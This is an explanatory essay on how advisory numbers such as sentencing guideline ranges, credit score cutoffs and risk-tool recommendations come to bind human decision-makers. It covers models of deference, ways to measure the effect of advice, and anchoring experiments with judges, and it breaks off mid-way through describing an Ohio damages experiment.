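# How advisory numbers come to bind the people they advise

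## What an advisory number is and when it counts as binding

An advisory number is a score, range or threshold that a decision-maker may or must consider but is formally free not to follow. Federal judges in the United States work with one at almost every sentencing. For a crime at offense level 24 and a defendant in criminal history category II, for example, the federal sentencing guidelines give a range of 57 to 71 months in prison. The judge must calculate and consider that range, but may impose 40 months or 90, within any minimum and maximum Congress has set for the crime, because the guidelines have been advisory since the Supreme Court's *Booker* ruling in 2005.

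A credit score condenses a borrower's financial history into one number, which lenders use to rank borrowers by how likely they are to repay. The score itself does not require a loan officer to turn anyone down, but somebody picks a cutoff, such as 620 in American mortgage lending, and treats applicants above and below it differently.

Clinical guidelines often contain thresholds too, such as a daily dose above which a prescriber should pause and reassess the patient. The guidelines usually leave room for judgment, so a doctor with a good reason to exceed the threshold may do so.

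People who receive advisory numbers sometimes treat them as rules and sometimes ignore them. It takes some care to tell which has happened, because a person who agrees with a number might have reached the same view without it.

### How to read the sentencing table

The 57-to-71-month range comes from a grid, the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing Table* (2025). Its 43 rows are offense levels, which rise with the seriousness of the crime, and its six columns are criminal history categories, which rise with the defendant's record. Each of the 258 boxes holds a guideline range, the span of months that the guidelines produce for a case. The range is 57 to 71 months at level 24 in category II, and 63 to 78 months one row down or one column to the right. Neighboring ranges overlap, so a 65-month sentence fits both. The 57-to-71-month range appears once in every column. A defendant with little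 or no record reaches it at level 25, and one in the highest criminal history category reaches it at level 18.

The table also has four zones, which govern the type of sentence. Level 24 is in Zone D, where the guidelines allow only imprisonment, while in Zone A they allow probation alone. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *2026 Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines, Policy Statements, and Official Commentary* (2026) added an explanation of the axes and zones before the table without changing the numbers.

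The judge uses the grid in the first of two steps, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Sentencing Process* (2026). The judge first finds the range and considers whether the facts justify a "departure" to a higher or lower one. The judge then weighs seven factors that Congress wrote into the sentencing statute, and a sentence that changes at this stage is a "variance". The Congressional Research Service describes the guidelines as the "starting point and anchor" for every federal sentence. In psychology, anchoring is the pull of a number seen first on a later numerical judgment, even when the number is irrelevant.

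### Predictions, recommendations and rules

A credit score is a prediction of what will happen, and a guideline range is a recommendation about what to do. Predictions and recommendations often appear on the same screen, and people call both "the algorithm", but turning a prediction into a recommendation requires a decision about values.

*Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) uses a hiring example to show how a prediction becomes a recommendation. Let *p* be the predicted chance that an applicant will be a good worker, *B* the loss from hiring a bad one and *G* the loss from turning a good one away. Hiring has an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × *B*, and rejecting has an expected loss of *p* × *G*, so hiring is the better choice when *p* is at least *B* / (*B* + *G*). If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%,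 and software should recommend hiring an applicant with a 60% chance. If a bad hire is three times as bad as a missed good one, the threshold is 75%, and the software should recommend rejecting the same applicant even though the prediction is still 60%.

In criminal justice, it is harder to agree on how bad each kind of error is. A lower threshold for "high risk" catches more of the people who will reoffend but also mislabels more of those who won't. In *Man and Machine*, a review of risk tools for judges, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) ask whether a 20%, 35% or 45% chance of reoffending should count as high risk, and they call the choice normative rather than empirical. That seems right, because better data would make the percentages more accurate but wouldn't settle where to set the threshold.

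Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, places decision systems on a spectrum with four positions. In the first, for example, a loan officer reads the file and sees no number. In the second, the officer also sees a predicted risk of default. In the third, the officer sees both the prediction and a recommendation to reject. In the fourth, the software rejects the application and the officer has no say. Most research on algorithms in use compares the first position with the second or third, and Albright points out that this can confuse the effect of new information with the effect of a suggested action.

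A presumptive guideline lies between a recommendation and a rule, because a decision-maker must follow it unless they give an accepted reason. An assistive system is software that its maker, user or regulator says supports a human decision but does not make it. Calling software assistive implies that it belongs somewhere in the middle of this spectrum, but whether it stays there in practice depends on what happens to people who disagree with it.

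### What makes advice binding in practice

Advice is de facto binding when no rule forbids deviating from it, but it still changes decisions because deviating has serious drawbacks or is practically impossible. A deviation is any decision that differs from the recommendation. When the recommendation comes from software, a deviation is usually called an override.

A dose warning binds a doctor who still thinks the higher dose is right but lowers it because going over the line would mean an awkward review. A doctor who lowers the dose after learning something from the warning has taken advice and is not bound. The deviation cost is the extra blame, paperwork, review or risk that falls on someone who deviates. Albright cites a school therapist who could not see how to let a patient go home once the software had marked that patient as high risk. Earlier, McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic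 Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, modeled the recommended action as a kind of default, with a penalty for decision-makers who depart from it.

A lack of time can also make an advisory number binding. The review burden is the time and effort needed to examine a case closely enough to judge it without the number. An officer with forty files to clear before evening may have full authority to disagree with the number but no realistic chance of forming an independent view.

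### Why agreement is a poor measure

Officials most often have the agreement rate to hand, which is the share of decisions that match the recommendation, whatever the reason. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentence Imposed Relative to the Guideline Range* reports a rate of 51.5% for fiscal year 2025, with judges sentencing within the range in 33,979 of 66,036 cases. The figure rises to 68.8% if it includes departures, which are sentences outside the range on grounds the guidelines themselves provide, such as helping prosecutors. Judges stayed within the range in 11.8% of cases in the Northern District of California and 76.4% in the Western District of Texas.

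Judges in Western Texas may follow the table because they think its ranges are about right for the cases they see. The mix of crimes also affects how often judges stay within the range. Nationally, they did so in 69.8% of immigration cases and 29.0% of drug trafficking cases. The Texas and California figures therefore don't show that the table binds judges in one state and not the other.

The agreement rate needs to be compared with the same decisions made without the number. Suppose 100 judges see a recommended sentence and 80 impose it. If 70 would have chosen that sentence unaided, the advice changed 10 decisions, and reporting "80% compliance" would overstate its influence eightfold. Its influence can also be measured as a share of the decisions it could have changed. Thirty judges would have chosen a different sentence on their own, and a third of them adopted the recommended one. *Beyond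 AI advice* (2026) estimates acceptance of AI advice in roughly this way when it has only separate groups with and without advice, dividing the actual change by the share of unaided people who disagreed with the advice.

The 10 is a net figure. It would be the same if 13 judges moved toward the number and 3 moved away from it in irritation. McLaughlin and Spiess classify people by what they would do on hearing "yes", on hearing "no" and on hearing nothing. Someone who *ignores* the advice decides the same way in all three cases, someone who *complies* follows whichever recommendation comes, and someone who *defies* it does the opposite. The fourth type, *change*, makes one choice when left alone and the other after any recommendation. McLaughlin and Spiess assume that nobody is of the last two types, because a sensible recommendation should only move people toward it. Even then, if a judge's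 decision matches the number once, we can't tell whether the judge ignored the advice or complied with it. The 70 judges who would have agreed anyway might have followed a different number just as readily.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which chance determined whether the judge at a bail hearing saw the recommendation of a risk tool, the Public Safety Assessment. The researchers could compute the recommendation either way. Judges' decisions matched it in 69.9% of cases when they did not see it and in 75.5% when they did. Seeing the recommendation therefore changed about 5.6 decisions in 100, with a standard error of 2.0, and most of the agreement that looks like obedience would have occurred without it.

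Advice can change many decisions even when most people reject it. If 5 judges in 100 would choose a particular sentence unaided and 35 choose it once it is recommended, the advice has changed 30 decisions, but 65 judges have still rejected it. Albright found a smaller effect in Kentucky. Among defendants just below the high-risk cutoff, a recommendation of release without money bail raised such releases from 18% to about 28%, so judges still rejected the recommendation for roughly seven in ten of these defendants.

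When the advice is a number of months, a dose or a sum of money, people can also move part of the way toward it. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 400 South Korean employees divided a hypothetical pension balance among eleven products, then saw one of two AI-generated portfolios, aggressive or conservative, assigned at random. Of the participants, 81% revised their choice. Among those, 95% moved toward the advice, but they made only about half of the suggested adjustment. Overall, 37% of the difference between the two portfolios passed through to the final choices. A count of exact matches would have missed most of that influence. The advice was not binding in the sense used here, because participants could keep their first choice without penalty.

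Some advice has little influence. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions, and that judges often override them.

### Two ways to find the effect of a number

Assigning the advice at random, as in Dane County, is the most reliable way to learn what people would have done without it. Where that hasn't been done, researchers mostly rely on two substitutes.

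Regression discontinuity compares cases just either side of a threshold. Suppose a bank's software recommends approval at a score of 600 or more. Applicants at 599 and 601 pose nearly the same risk, so if officers approve 50% of applicants at 599 and 70% at 601, the recommendation probably accounts for the 20-percentage-point difference. The inference fails if something else also changes at 600, such as the interest rate, or if applicants can nudge their scores over the threshold. It also holds only for scores near 600, and officers may respond quite differently to a recommendation for an applicant at 750.

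Difference-in-differences compares changes over time between a group that a new policy affects and a group that it doesn't. Suppose a court begins to recommend release for low-risk defendants in June and makes no recommendation for high-risk ones. Release rises from 30% to 50% among low-risk defendants and from 15% to 20% among high-risk ones. Researchers use the 5-point rise in the high-risk group to estimate the effect of everything else that changed that summer, and they attribute the other 15 points of the low-risk group's rise to the recommendation. This is valid only if release rates in the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the recommendation. Nobody can observe that, so researchers check whether the rates moved together in earlier months.

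Albright combines the two methods by measuring the jump at a threshold before and after the recommendations began and subtracting one from the other, which removes any jump that was already there. Neither method alone is enough to establish why people changed their decisions. To separate learning from fear of blame, a researcher needs further evidence, for instance from a setting where people already had the prediction and only the recommendation was new.

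### Whether following the number is a mistake

Not every sign of influence is a failure. Unaided people are inconsistent, whereas a formula treats the same recorded facts the same way each time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list fatigue and a defendant's demeanor among the things that can sway a judge but carry little information. Albright cites an estimate that handing bail decisions to a predictive algorithm could cut the jail population by 42% with no change in crime.

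Overriding good advice also does harm. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment with an AI adviser that was right 75% of the time, people overrode correct advice in 20.8% of trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, for a total of 30.5%. They rejected wrong advice somewhat more readily, about 39% of the time compared with 28% for correct advice. But correct advice was three times as common, so on balance overriding the adviser lowered their accuracy.

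However, an error in a number that everyone follows affects every case where it is used, not just the cases of one judge. In Dane County, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the tool's recommendations alone did worse than the judge's own decisions, mostly because they called for cash bail for too many people who would have caused no trouble, so more deference would have meant more mistakes. Experts don't reliably filter out bad advice either. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), when an AI system wrongly advised clinicians against high-quality treatment plans, the share who chose those plans fell from 15.5% to 4.1%.

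The case for discretion depends on whether people who deviate from the number do better than the number would have done in those cases. They may know things that the number leaves out, or they may only think they do. Researchers can check part of the answer for bail, since released defendants either return to court or don't, but no later event shows that a 57-month sentence was the right length. The guidelines can make judges' sentences more alike, and people who think the ranges are too harsh will count that as a harm.

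## Models of why people follow a number they may ignore

A judge may follow a risk tool's recommendation to detain a defendant for any of four reasons. The judge may learn something about the defendant from the recommendation. It may raise the judge's estimate of the risk even when it contains no new information. The judge may worry about the consequences if a defendant released against the tool's advice commits a crime. Or the judge may rely on the recommendation because there is no time to study the file.

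The decision to follow an advisory number looks the same from outside whatever the judge's reason, but what a court should do about it depends on that reason. Promising that nobody will be blamed for deviating might help a judge who fears blame, but it does little for one who is overworked.

### Information and anchoring

Suppose a judge thinks a defendant has a 20% chance of misconduct, meaning a new crime or a missed court date, and would detain anyone at 25% or more. A risk tool flags for detention 60% of the people who would commit misconduct and 30% of those who wouldn't. Of 100 defendants like this one, 20 would commit misconduct, and the tool flags 12 of them. It also flags 24 of the other 80. Since 12 of the 36 flagged defendants would commit misconduct, the judge should raise the estimate from 20% to 33% if the tool recommends detention, and lower it to 12.5% if the tool recommends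 release.

If the tool flagged both groups equally often, its recommendation would carry no information, and a judge who knew that wouldn't change the estimate. Neither would a judge who had already taken into account everything the tool uses. Under this explanation, people follow a number only as far as it adds to what they know.

Anchoring can pull people toward a number even when it carries no information. Put simply, people start at the number and adjust toward their own view, but not far enough. A judge who would have chosen a sentence of 40 months sees 60 months first and settles on 45. Experimenters test for anchoring with plainly irrelevant numbers, because any effect those numbers have can't come from information about the case.

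A partial move toward a number is weaker evidence of anchoring, since a careful person also averages two uncertain opinions. The order of events can help distinguish the two, because anchoring should be stronger when people see the number before forming a view, while information is equally useful whenever they see it. The South Korean employees in the pension experiment had chosen a portfolio before they saw the advice, so the anchor may have been their own first choice.

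### An extra loss for being wrong against advice

Fear of blame can change a judge's decision without changing the judge's estimate of the risk. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model this possibility as recommendation-dependent preferences. In their model, a decision-maker chooses between a safe action and a risky one, here detention and release. The recommendation may change the decision-maker's estimate of the risk, but it also adds a loss to any mistake made by going against it.

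Suppose a judge assigns a loss of 1 to a needless detention and a loss of 3 to misconduct after release, and estimates the chance of misconduct as *p*. The expected loss from release is 3*p*. Detention is a mistake only if the defendant would have behaved, so its expected loss is 1 − *p*. Release is better when 3*p* < 1 − *p*, so the judge releases anyone whose estimated risk is below 25%.

Now the tool recommends detention, and the judge expects an extra loss of 1 if they release the defendant anyway and misconduct follows, perhaps from an angry headline or an official inquiry. The expected loss from release rises to 4*p*. Release is better only when 4*p* < 1 − *p*, so the cutoff falls to 20%. A judge who puts a defendant's risk at 22% would have released them without the recommendation but now detains them, despite having learned nothing new. Excluding the judge's extra loss, the expected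 loss is 0.66 from release and 0.78 from detention, so the recommendation has made the decision worse.

The same pressure can also favor release. If the tool recommends release and a needless detention against that advice carries an extra penalty of 1, the cutoff rises to 40%. McLaughlin and Spiess expect the pressure to be lopsided in practice, because some mistakes are much easier to see than others. A released defendant who commits a crime may make the news, while nobody can observe how a jailed defendant would have behaved outside. Similarly, a manager who turns away a good applicant never sees the work that person would have done.

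McLaughlin and Spiess prove that a larger extra loss never makes people follow recommendations less often, and can make them follow more often. The pressure matters most in uncertain cases. A judge who is sure that a defendant will behave has no mistake to fear and can release them whatever the tool recommends. As the extra loss grows without limit, judges deviate from the recommendation only when they are sure.

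Paperwork differs from fear of blame because a judge who must write a page of reasons for each deviation has to do so even if the decision turns out well. If the burden of writing the page is 0.2 on the same scale, the cutoff after a "detain" recommendation is again 20%. But if the burden is greater than 1, the judge will detain even a defendant who is certain to behave. Easy cases can therefore help distinguish the two, since paperwork deters deviation there and fear of blame for mistakes does not.

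The extra loss may lead a judge to defer even if no one reviews the case. McLaughlin and Spiess also derive it from prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes against a reference point and mind losses more than they value equal gains. If the recommended action is the reference point and losses count double, misconduct after a rejected "detain" feels like a loss of 6 instead of 3, and the cutoff falls to about 14%.

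The regret or blame that comes with going against a norm can also push people away from a number. In an office where nobody trusts the software, a worker who makes a mistake by following it may have to justify themselves more than one who ignored it. *Would I regret being different?* (2025), an experiment on social norms and the use of AI, found that going against the norm increased regret, and that relying on AI caused more regret than relying on human advice. It made no significant difference whether the norm in favor of AI came from colleagues or superiors.

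### How much harm the pressure does

McLaughlin and Spiess prove that pressure to follow recommendations can make having them worse than having none, but not that the harm is usually large. In one of their examples, the judge and the machine each receive a separate clue, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the defendant commits misconduct if the two clues add up to 1 or more. With the loss values used above for bail decisions, a judge working alone has an average loss of 0.375 per defendant. If the machine recommends detention whenever its clue is above one half and release otherwise, a judge who feels no pressure has an average loss of 0.188.

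Adding an extra loss of 1 for misconduct after a rejected "detain" raises the average loss only to 0.189, so almost all of this improvement remains. Even a judge too frightened ever to reject "detain" has an average loss of 0.219, far lower than that of a judge working alone. Recommendations do so well here because the machine's information is as good as the judge's. If it were much worse, frightened judges would be setting aside their own better information to follow it.

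McLaughlin and Spiess acknowledge that pressure can even improve decisions when the judge's priorities are wrong. Suppose a judge releases defendants with risks of up to 25% when the losses to the public justify a cutoff of 20%. An extra loss of 1 after a "detain" recommendation would correct the error in those cases. This matters for the argument about discretion, because whether the pressure distorts or corrects a decision depends on whose losses are the right ones to use.

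### Withholding some recommendations

McLaughlin and Spiess propose withholding the recommendation in some cases. The designer adds a neutral response alongside "detain" and "release", and uses it unless the tool's recommendation would probably improve on the judge's unaided decision. If a mistake after a neutral response brings no extra blame, the judge returns to the 25% cutoff in those cases. They prove that some policy of this kind always does at least as well, on average, as both the judge alone and the machine alone.

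In the two-clue example, if judges feel no pressure, the designer would have the tool recommend release when the machine's clue is below one third, detention when it is above two thirds, and nothing in between. If judges fear going against "detain", both cutoffs should rise so that the tool recommends detention less often.

The idea also applies when judges see a percentage instead of a recommendation, but hiding a mid-range score then removes information that an unpressured judge would have used well, so it helps only if the pressure is bad enough. Judges may also learn what a missing score means. If a tool withholds only scores between 20% and 30%, a missing score is almost as informative as "25%".

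In later work, McLaughlin and Spiess tested several ways of designing recommendations in a hypothetical hiring task, with 25 decisions for each participant. The best algorithm was designed on the assumption that people comply only when they are unsure. Participants who used it did better than unaided people and better than the best algorithm on its own. This is unusual, since people with algorithmic help outperformed both in only 16 of the 53 studies in a review that McLaughlin and Spiess cite. But online participants have no career to protect, so the experiment is better evidence about how recommendations fill gaps in people's judgment than about how they relieve fear of blame.

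Withholding some advice may also change how people treat the rest. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, gave participants a series of personal finance decisions and an AI adviser that either advised on every one or skipped some at random. The advice was equally good in both groups, and participants never learned whether it was right. Skipping some decisions raised acceptance of the remaining advice among people who considered themselves financially expert, but tended to lower it among those who didn't. A designer who withholds some advice to protect people's independence may therefore make the most confident users more likely to follow the rest.

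### Why effort can lead people either way

Wolczynski and colleagues attribute their result to the effort of reconciling advice with one's own opinion. When the adviser commented on every decision, the self-described experts accepted less of its advice as the experiment went on, even though the advice was always appropriate. Wolczynski and colleagues also cite a study in which radiologists in two of three departments found engaging with an AI tool so taxing that they stopped using its output in their final judgments.

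Effort seems to have the opposite effect on people who haven't yet formed an opinion. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) describes a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey of automated aids in aviation, medicine and the military. They attributed overreliance to how people divide their attention, and people were especially likely to accept automated advice without checking it when under mental load.

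The two findings are compatible. A radiologist who has already read the scan saves effort by ignoring the software, while an official who would have to open a thick file to form a view saves effort by following the number. To predict from how hard people are working whether they will follow the number, we also need to know what they would do if they stopped thinking about the case.

The term "rubber-stamping", which critics often use for unexamined agreement, covers more than one motive. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) mentions officials who lack the time, context or skill to decide properly, and people who follow the computer to minimize their own responsibility. More time would help an overloaded official but might not change the behavior of one who wants to avoid responsibility.

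### A model of when to stop looking

Economists can model the burden of review as a cost. In *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, Bubb and Kaufman (2011) try to explain why mortgage lending changes abruptly at credit scores such as 620. They show how a review cost can produce a sharp cutoff in a smooth score even when nobody is afraid or mistaken.

In their model, a lender considers loans of $1. An applicant's score, *x*, is also the share of people with that score who would repay, and the rest would repay nothing. The lender can charge up to *R* per dollar lent, including the return of the dollar itself. Before deciding, it can investigate an applicant at a cost of *c*, for example by interviewing them or reviewing their finances by hand. Investigation exposes a would-be defaulter with probability *s* and never wrongly flags a good borrower.

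If the lender skips the investigation, its expected profit is *xR* − 1. Investigating costs *c* but gives the lender a (1 − *x*)*s* chance of catching a defaulter and saving the dollar, so its expected profit becomes *xR* − 1 + (1 − *x*)*s* − *c*. Among applicants worth considering at all, the lender therefore investigates if (1 − *x*)*s* exceeds *c*, which is true when *x* is below 1 − *c*/*s*.

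With *s* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.02, the line is at 0.96. Of 1,000 applicants with that score, 40 would default. Investigating everyone would cost $20 and catch 20 of the defaulters, saving $20, so the lender breaks even. At higher scores, each investigation costs the same but there are fewer defaulters to catch.

Just below the line, the lender investigates all 1,000 applicants, turns down the 20 likely defaulters it finds and lends to the other 980, of whom 20 default, or about 2%. Just above the line, it lends to all 1,000 without investigating, and about 40 default, or 4%. The default rate among loans made roughly doubles at the line, so borrowers with slightly better scores default more often than almost identical borrowers just below them.

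Below a lower line, a loan isn't worth making even after an investigation. That line is at (1 − *s* + *c*)/(*R* − *s*), or about 0.87 if the lender can charge 10% interest. The lender investigates applicants who score between 0.87 and 0.96. Without investigating, it rejects those below that range and approves those above it. If it couldn't investigate anyone, it would need a score of about 0.91 to break even, so applicants between 0.87 and 0.91 have a chance at a loan only because the lender is willing to investigate them.

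In this model, the score determines how much attention an applicant gets. A lender is free to reject someone with a score of 0.97, and might want to after an interview, but it never holds the interview because doing so costs more than it is worth on average. Skipping the interview can be sensible for the lender and still lead to a bad loan that an interview would have prevented.

The sharp line depends on investigation being all or nothing. If loan officers could look a little harder at each slightly lower score, their decisions would change gradually. Bubb and Kaufman argue that managers can't easily specify or monitor such gradations, although they can require an interview. Several levels of review would produce several lines. Lenders with different costs would also draw their lines in different places, so a line shared by a whole industry needs a further explanation, such as common guidelines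 or software. The best line would also vary between applicants if lenders had other useful information about them, so Bubb and Kaufman regard cutoffs as imperfect rules of thumb.

The effort of review and fear of blame can also reinforce each other. Suppose a loan officer expects trouble worth 0.5 for rejecting an applicant whom software has approved. Catching a defaulter is now worth only 0.5 to the officer, who investigates if (1 − *x*) × 0.5 × 0.5 exceeds 0.02. The score below which the officer investigates drops from 0.96 to 0.92, and applicants between those scores get loans without a closer look. The officer skips these reviews partly because a discovery would be awkward to act on, though the reason may seem to be only a lack of time.

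### Telling the explanations apart

Researchers can separate the four explanations by changing one thing at a time. If people still follow a number they know is meaningless, they aren't following it for its information. If they stop once their decisions are private, they were probably following it to avoid blame. Learning is a less likely explanation when people already had the prediction before the recommendation was added, as in Albright's test.

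A score that only condenses a file is useful to a judge who hasn't read the file, even though it adds nothing for one who has. The effort of reviewing a file can therefore lead people to rely on a score that contains no new facts, but it gives them no reason to rely on a score they know to be random.

Experience weakens some explanations more than others. People who know more have less to learn from a number, and they are more often sure of themselves, so they fear mistakes less. But an experienced judge may face the same inquiry as a new one. Experience can also lower the cost of a review. In the lending example, halving the cost of an investigation moves the line from 0.96 to 0.98 but doesn't remove it, so the lender examines more people.

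A jump in decisions at a threshold does not by itself show whether people follow a number for its information or from fear of blame. People who see only whether a case is labeled "high risk" get different information on each side of the threshold, so their decisions may jump for that reason alone. Fear of blame also produces a jump if the blame begins at the threshold, but McLaughlin and Spiess also consider blame that grows gradually with the score, which produces no jump.

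| Explanation | Does the effect survive when the number adds no information? | Does it depend on audit or blame? | Does it shrink with experience? | Do decisions jump at thresholds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | No, unless people overrate the number | No | Usually, as people come to know more themselves | Only if people see a label that changes at the line and not the score behind it |
| Anchoring | Yes | No | Not necessarily | Not if the number itself changes gradually |
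| Deviation cost | Yes | Yes, unless the extra loss is purely psychological | Partly: people are sure more often, but the penalty may remain | Yes, where the recommended action changes, unless the penalty grows gradually |
| Review cost | Yes, if the number condenses a file people haven't read; no, if they know it is random | No, though blame can make review less worthwhile | Yes, if experience makes review quicker or more accurate | Yes, where a closer look stops being worth its cost |

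## Anchoring experiments with judges

One of the simplest tests of anchoring is to have people roll dice before they choose a defendant's sentence, because dice give no information about the defendant and nobody expects to be blamed for ignoring them.

### Sentences after a throw of the dice

*Playing dice with criminal sentences* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2006) reports this experiment, run in Germany with junior lawyers who had some courtroom experience. *Blind or Biased?* (Englich, 2006) describes the procedure. Participants read the file of a woman who had stolen from a supermarket for the twelfth time, along with the relevant passages of the penal code. They threw dice to set the prosecutor's demand and wrote the result on their questionnaires. The researchers had loaded the dice, so the demand was always either three or nine months on probation. Participants said whether it was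 too low, too high or just right, and then chose a sentence as if they were the judge.

Participants who had rolled the higher sentencing demand with the dice gave longer sentences. *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, 2021) puts the difference at 0.80 standard deviations. A standard deviation here measures how widely sentences varied within each group. Yet 79% of the participants said that the demand was irrelevant to their decision. If the dice had influenced only the other 21%, their sentences would have needed to differ by almost four standard deviations to produce that gap, which is hard to believe. With 52 participants, though, the size of the effect is uncertain.

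Retellings often describe these junior lawyers as experienced judges, but the experienced participants were in a companion experiment. In it, judges and prosecutors with an average of 13 years in the profession sentenced the same shoplifter. They were told that the prosecutor's demand, again three or nine months, was a random number. The average sentences under the two demands differed by 0.71 standard deviations.

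The researchers also tested numbers that a judge might actually hear. In a hypothetical rape case, a journalist phones to ask whether the sentence will be higher or lower than one year or, for other participants, three years. Participants did not answer the journalist, but those who heard "one year" gave an average sentence of 25.43 months and those who heard "three years" gave 33.38, according to Bennett (2014), in *Confronting Cognitive "Anchoring Effect" and "Blind Spot" Biases In Federal Sentencing*. The difference between the average sentences was about a third of the 24-month difference between the questions. Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, in *Anchoring effect*, report a similar proportion when a computer science student played the prosecutor. Judges who considered the student's demand for 34 months gave sentences almost 8 months longer than those who considered a demand for 12.

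### Less conspicuous anchors

Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie (2015), in *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?*, note that a judge asked to throw dice before passing sentence may wonder whether the exercise is serious. They looked for irrelevant numbers that would seem more natural, and gave written cases to more than 600 trial judges at conferences in the United States, Canada and the Netherlands.

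In one experiment, judges sentenced two unrelated defendants, one for manslaughter and one for a lesser crime, such as threatening someone with an unloaded gun. Half took the manslaughter case first. These judges gave the lesser offender more time than the others did, though the sentence in one case should have no bearing on the other.

| Judges | Lesser crime, sentenced first | Lesser crime, sentenced second | Manslaughter, sentenced first | Manslaughter, sentenced second |
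|---|---|---|---|---|
| US military | 1.15 years | 1.61 years | 8.52 years | 6.65 years |
| Arizona | 0.56 years | 0.82 years | 9.12 years | 9.06 years |
| Netherlands | 0.14 years | 0.76 years | 6.46 years | 5.79 years |

The order of the cases clearly changed the manslaughter sentence only among the military judges. Rachlinski and colleagues aren't sure why, but suggest that judges may feel freer to lengthen a short sentence than to shorten a long one. Case order affected the Arizona judges' sentences even though they had read that the lesser crime carried between six and eighteen months, with one year as the presumptive sentence.

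Another experiment used a legal limit on damages as the anchor, and mentioning the limit raised awards even though it was meant to hold them down. Canada caps damages for pain and suffering at an amount that rises with inflation. During the study, the cap was between 332,000 and 368,000 Canadian dollars. 115 Canadian judges decided how much to award a driver with lasting neck pain and headaches, an injury that seemed to merit far less than the cap. The median award was $57,500 among judges who were not reminded of the cap and $85,000 among those who were. Among 65 newly elected judges in New York, mentioning a hypothetical cap of $750,000 raised the median from $100,000 to $250,000.

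The Canadian result is weaker evidence of pure anchoring than it looks. Most of the effect came from the version in which the defendant mentioned the cap, where the median award rose from $45,000 to $100,000. When the reminder wasn't attributed to anyone, the median rose only from $55,000 to $60,000. Rachlinski and colleagues acknowledge that a defendant who brings up the maximum may seem to fear a large award, and that a judge could reasonably take this as a clue about the injury.

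Judges can also give very different sentences without seeing any number. In a third experiment, 71 American judges sentenced a man for manslaughter in years and gave an average of 9.7 years. Another 60 sentenced him in months and gave an average of 66.4 months, or about five and a half years. The judges could surely convert months to years. More likely, they had a sense of how serious the crime was but no settled idea of how much prison time it called for, which would make it easier for an anchor to influence them. The result doesn't mean that courts that sentence in months are more lenient, because judges who use the same unit every day may become used to it.

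### The average effect across studies

Bystranowski and colleagues pooled 93 results from 29 studies of numerical legal decisions, with 8,549 participants. On average, seeing a number moved decisions 0.58 standard deviations toward it, compared with seeing none. Decisions by people who saw a high number and people who saw a low one differed by an average of 0.91 standard deviations.

These averages are probably too high, because experiments that find nothing are harder to publish. Small studies should scatter on both sides of the true effect, so if those with weak results are missing, a statistical method called trim-and-fill can estimate how many and add them back. It added 14 results to each set of comparisons and lowered the averages to 0.40 and 0.62. If sentences for the same case had a standard deviation of ten months, seeing a number would shift the average sentence by about four months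 instead of six. The correction is rough, because the method works poorly when the true effect differs from study to study, as it probably does here.

Legal training seems to offer little protection. The average effect was 0.49 for professionals and 0.64 for laypeople in comparisons with people who saw no number, and 0.84 and 0.94 in comparisons of high and low numbers. Professionals did slightly better both times, but both differences could be due to chance. Bystranowski and colleagues also counted 244 law students as professionals, and few experiments gave the same case to both groups. Englich reports that experienced judges were as susceptible as junior lawyers and differed only in being more certain of their answers. This fits anchoring better than learning from the number, because learning should matter less with experience.

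A newer and much larger meta-analysis, *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, pools 2,601 results on anchoring in general. Judgments made after high and low anchors differed by about 0.83 standard deviations on average, and the difference remained large after corrections for publication bias. But the effect was weak or absent for incidental numbers, which people see without comparing them with the thing they are judging. Federal judges have to consider the guideline range, so it is not an incidental number.

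### How a number could pull a judgment

The oldest explanation of anchoring is insufficient adjustment, in which people start at the number and don't move far enough from it. Englich points out that this explanation works best for absurd numbers. Both three and nine months were plausible sentences for the shoplifter, so a judge had no obvious reason to adjust either. The more recent *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* reports no evidence that people adjust in one direction from an anchor.

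A second explanation is selective recall, which psychologists call selective accessibility. A judge who asks whether nine months could be right looks for facts that would justify it, such as the eleven earlier thefts. One who asks about three months may think of how little the goods were worth. The judge still has those facts in mind when choosing a sentence.

Rachlinski and colleagues favor a third account, scale distortion, in which the anchor changes what a unit seems to mean but not how the judge sees the case. They cite experiments by Frederick and Mochon in which people guessed a lower weight for a giraffe after guessing the weight of a raccoon. Guessing the raccoon's weight first didn't change people's estimates of the giraffe's height or of how many grand pianos would balance it. Similarly, a judge who has just imposed nine years may feel that six months is hardly a punishment for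 the next defendant, without thinking any worse of that defendant.

If anchors worked only by distorting the scale, each new number should distort it again and cancel the effect of the one before. In *Anchoring without scale distortion*, Bahník (2021) had people compare each of thirteen objects with a different random number on the same scale before estimating anything. Their later estimates for each object still leaned toward its own number, which suggests that people connect an anchor with a particular case. Bystranowski and colleagues think each theory may explain only part of anchoring.

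### Attempts to weaken the pull

If selective recall is at work, thinking of reasons why the number is wrong should weaken its effect. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found in 2000 that "considering the opposite" counteracted an anchor, but their participants were estimating the value of a used car. None of the experiments with judges described above tested this strategy on sentencing.

If the problem is the scale, judges need better reference points. Rachlinski and colleagues tested this with 242 judges in Ohio. The plaintiff, a schoolteacher, had lost his right arm in a road accident. While testifying, he mentioned that a "victim like me" on a television court show had received $150,000, $10 million or an unstated amount, depending on the version of the case. Half the judges also recalled a newspaper article about three real awards, from $214,000 for a lost thumb to $11 million for paralysis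 and severe brain damage.

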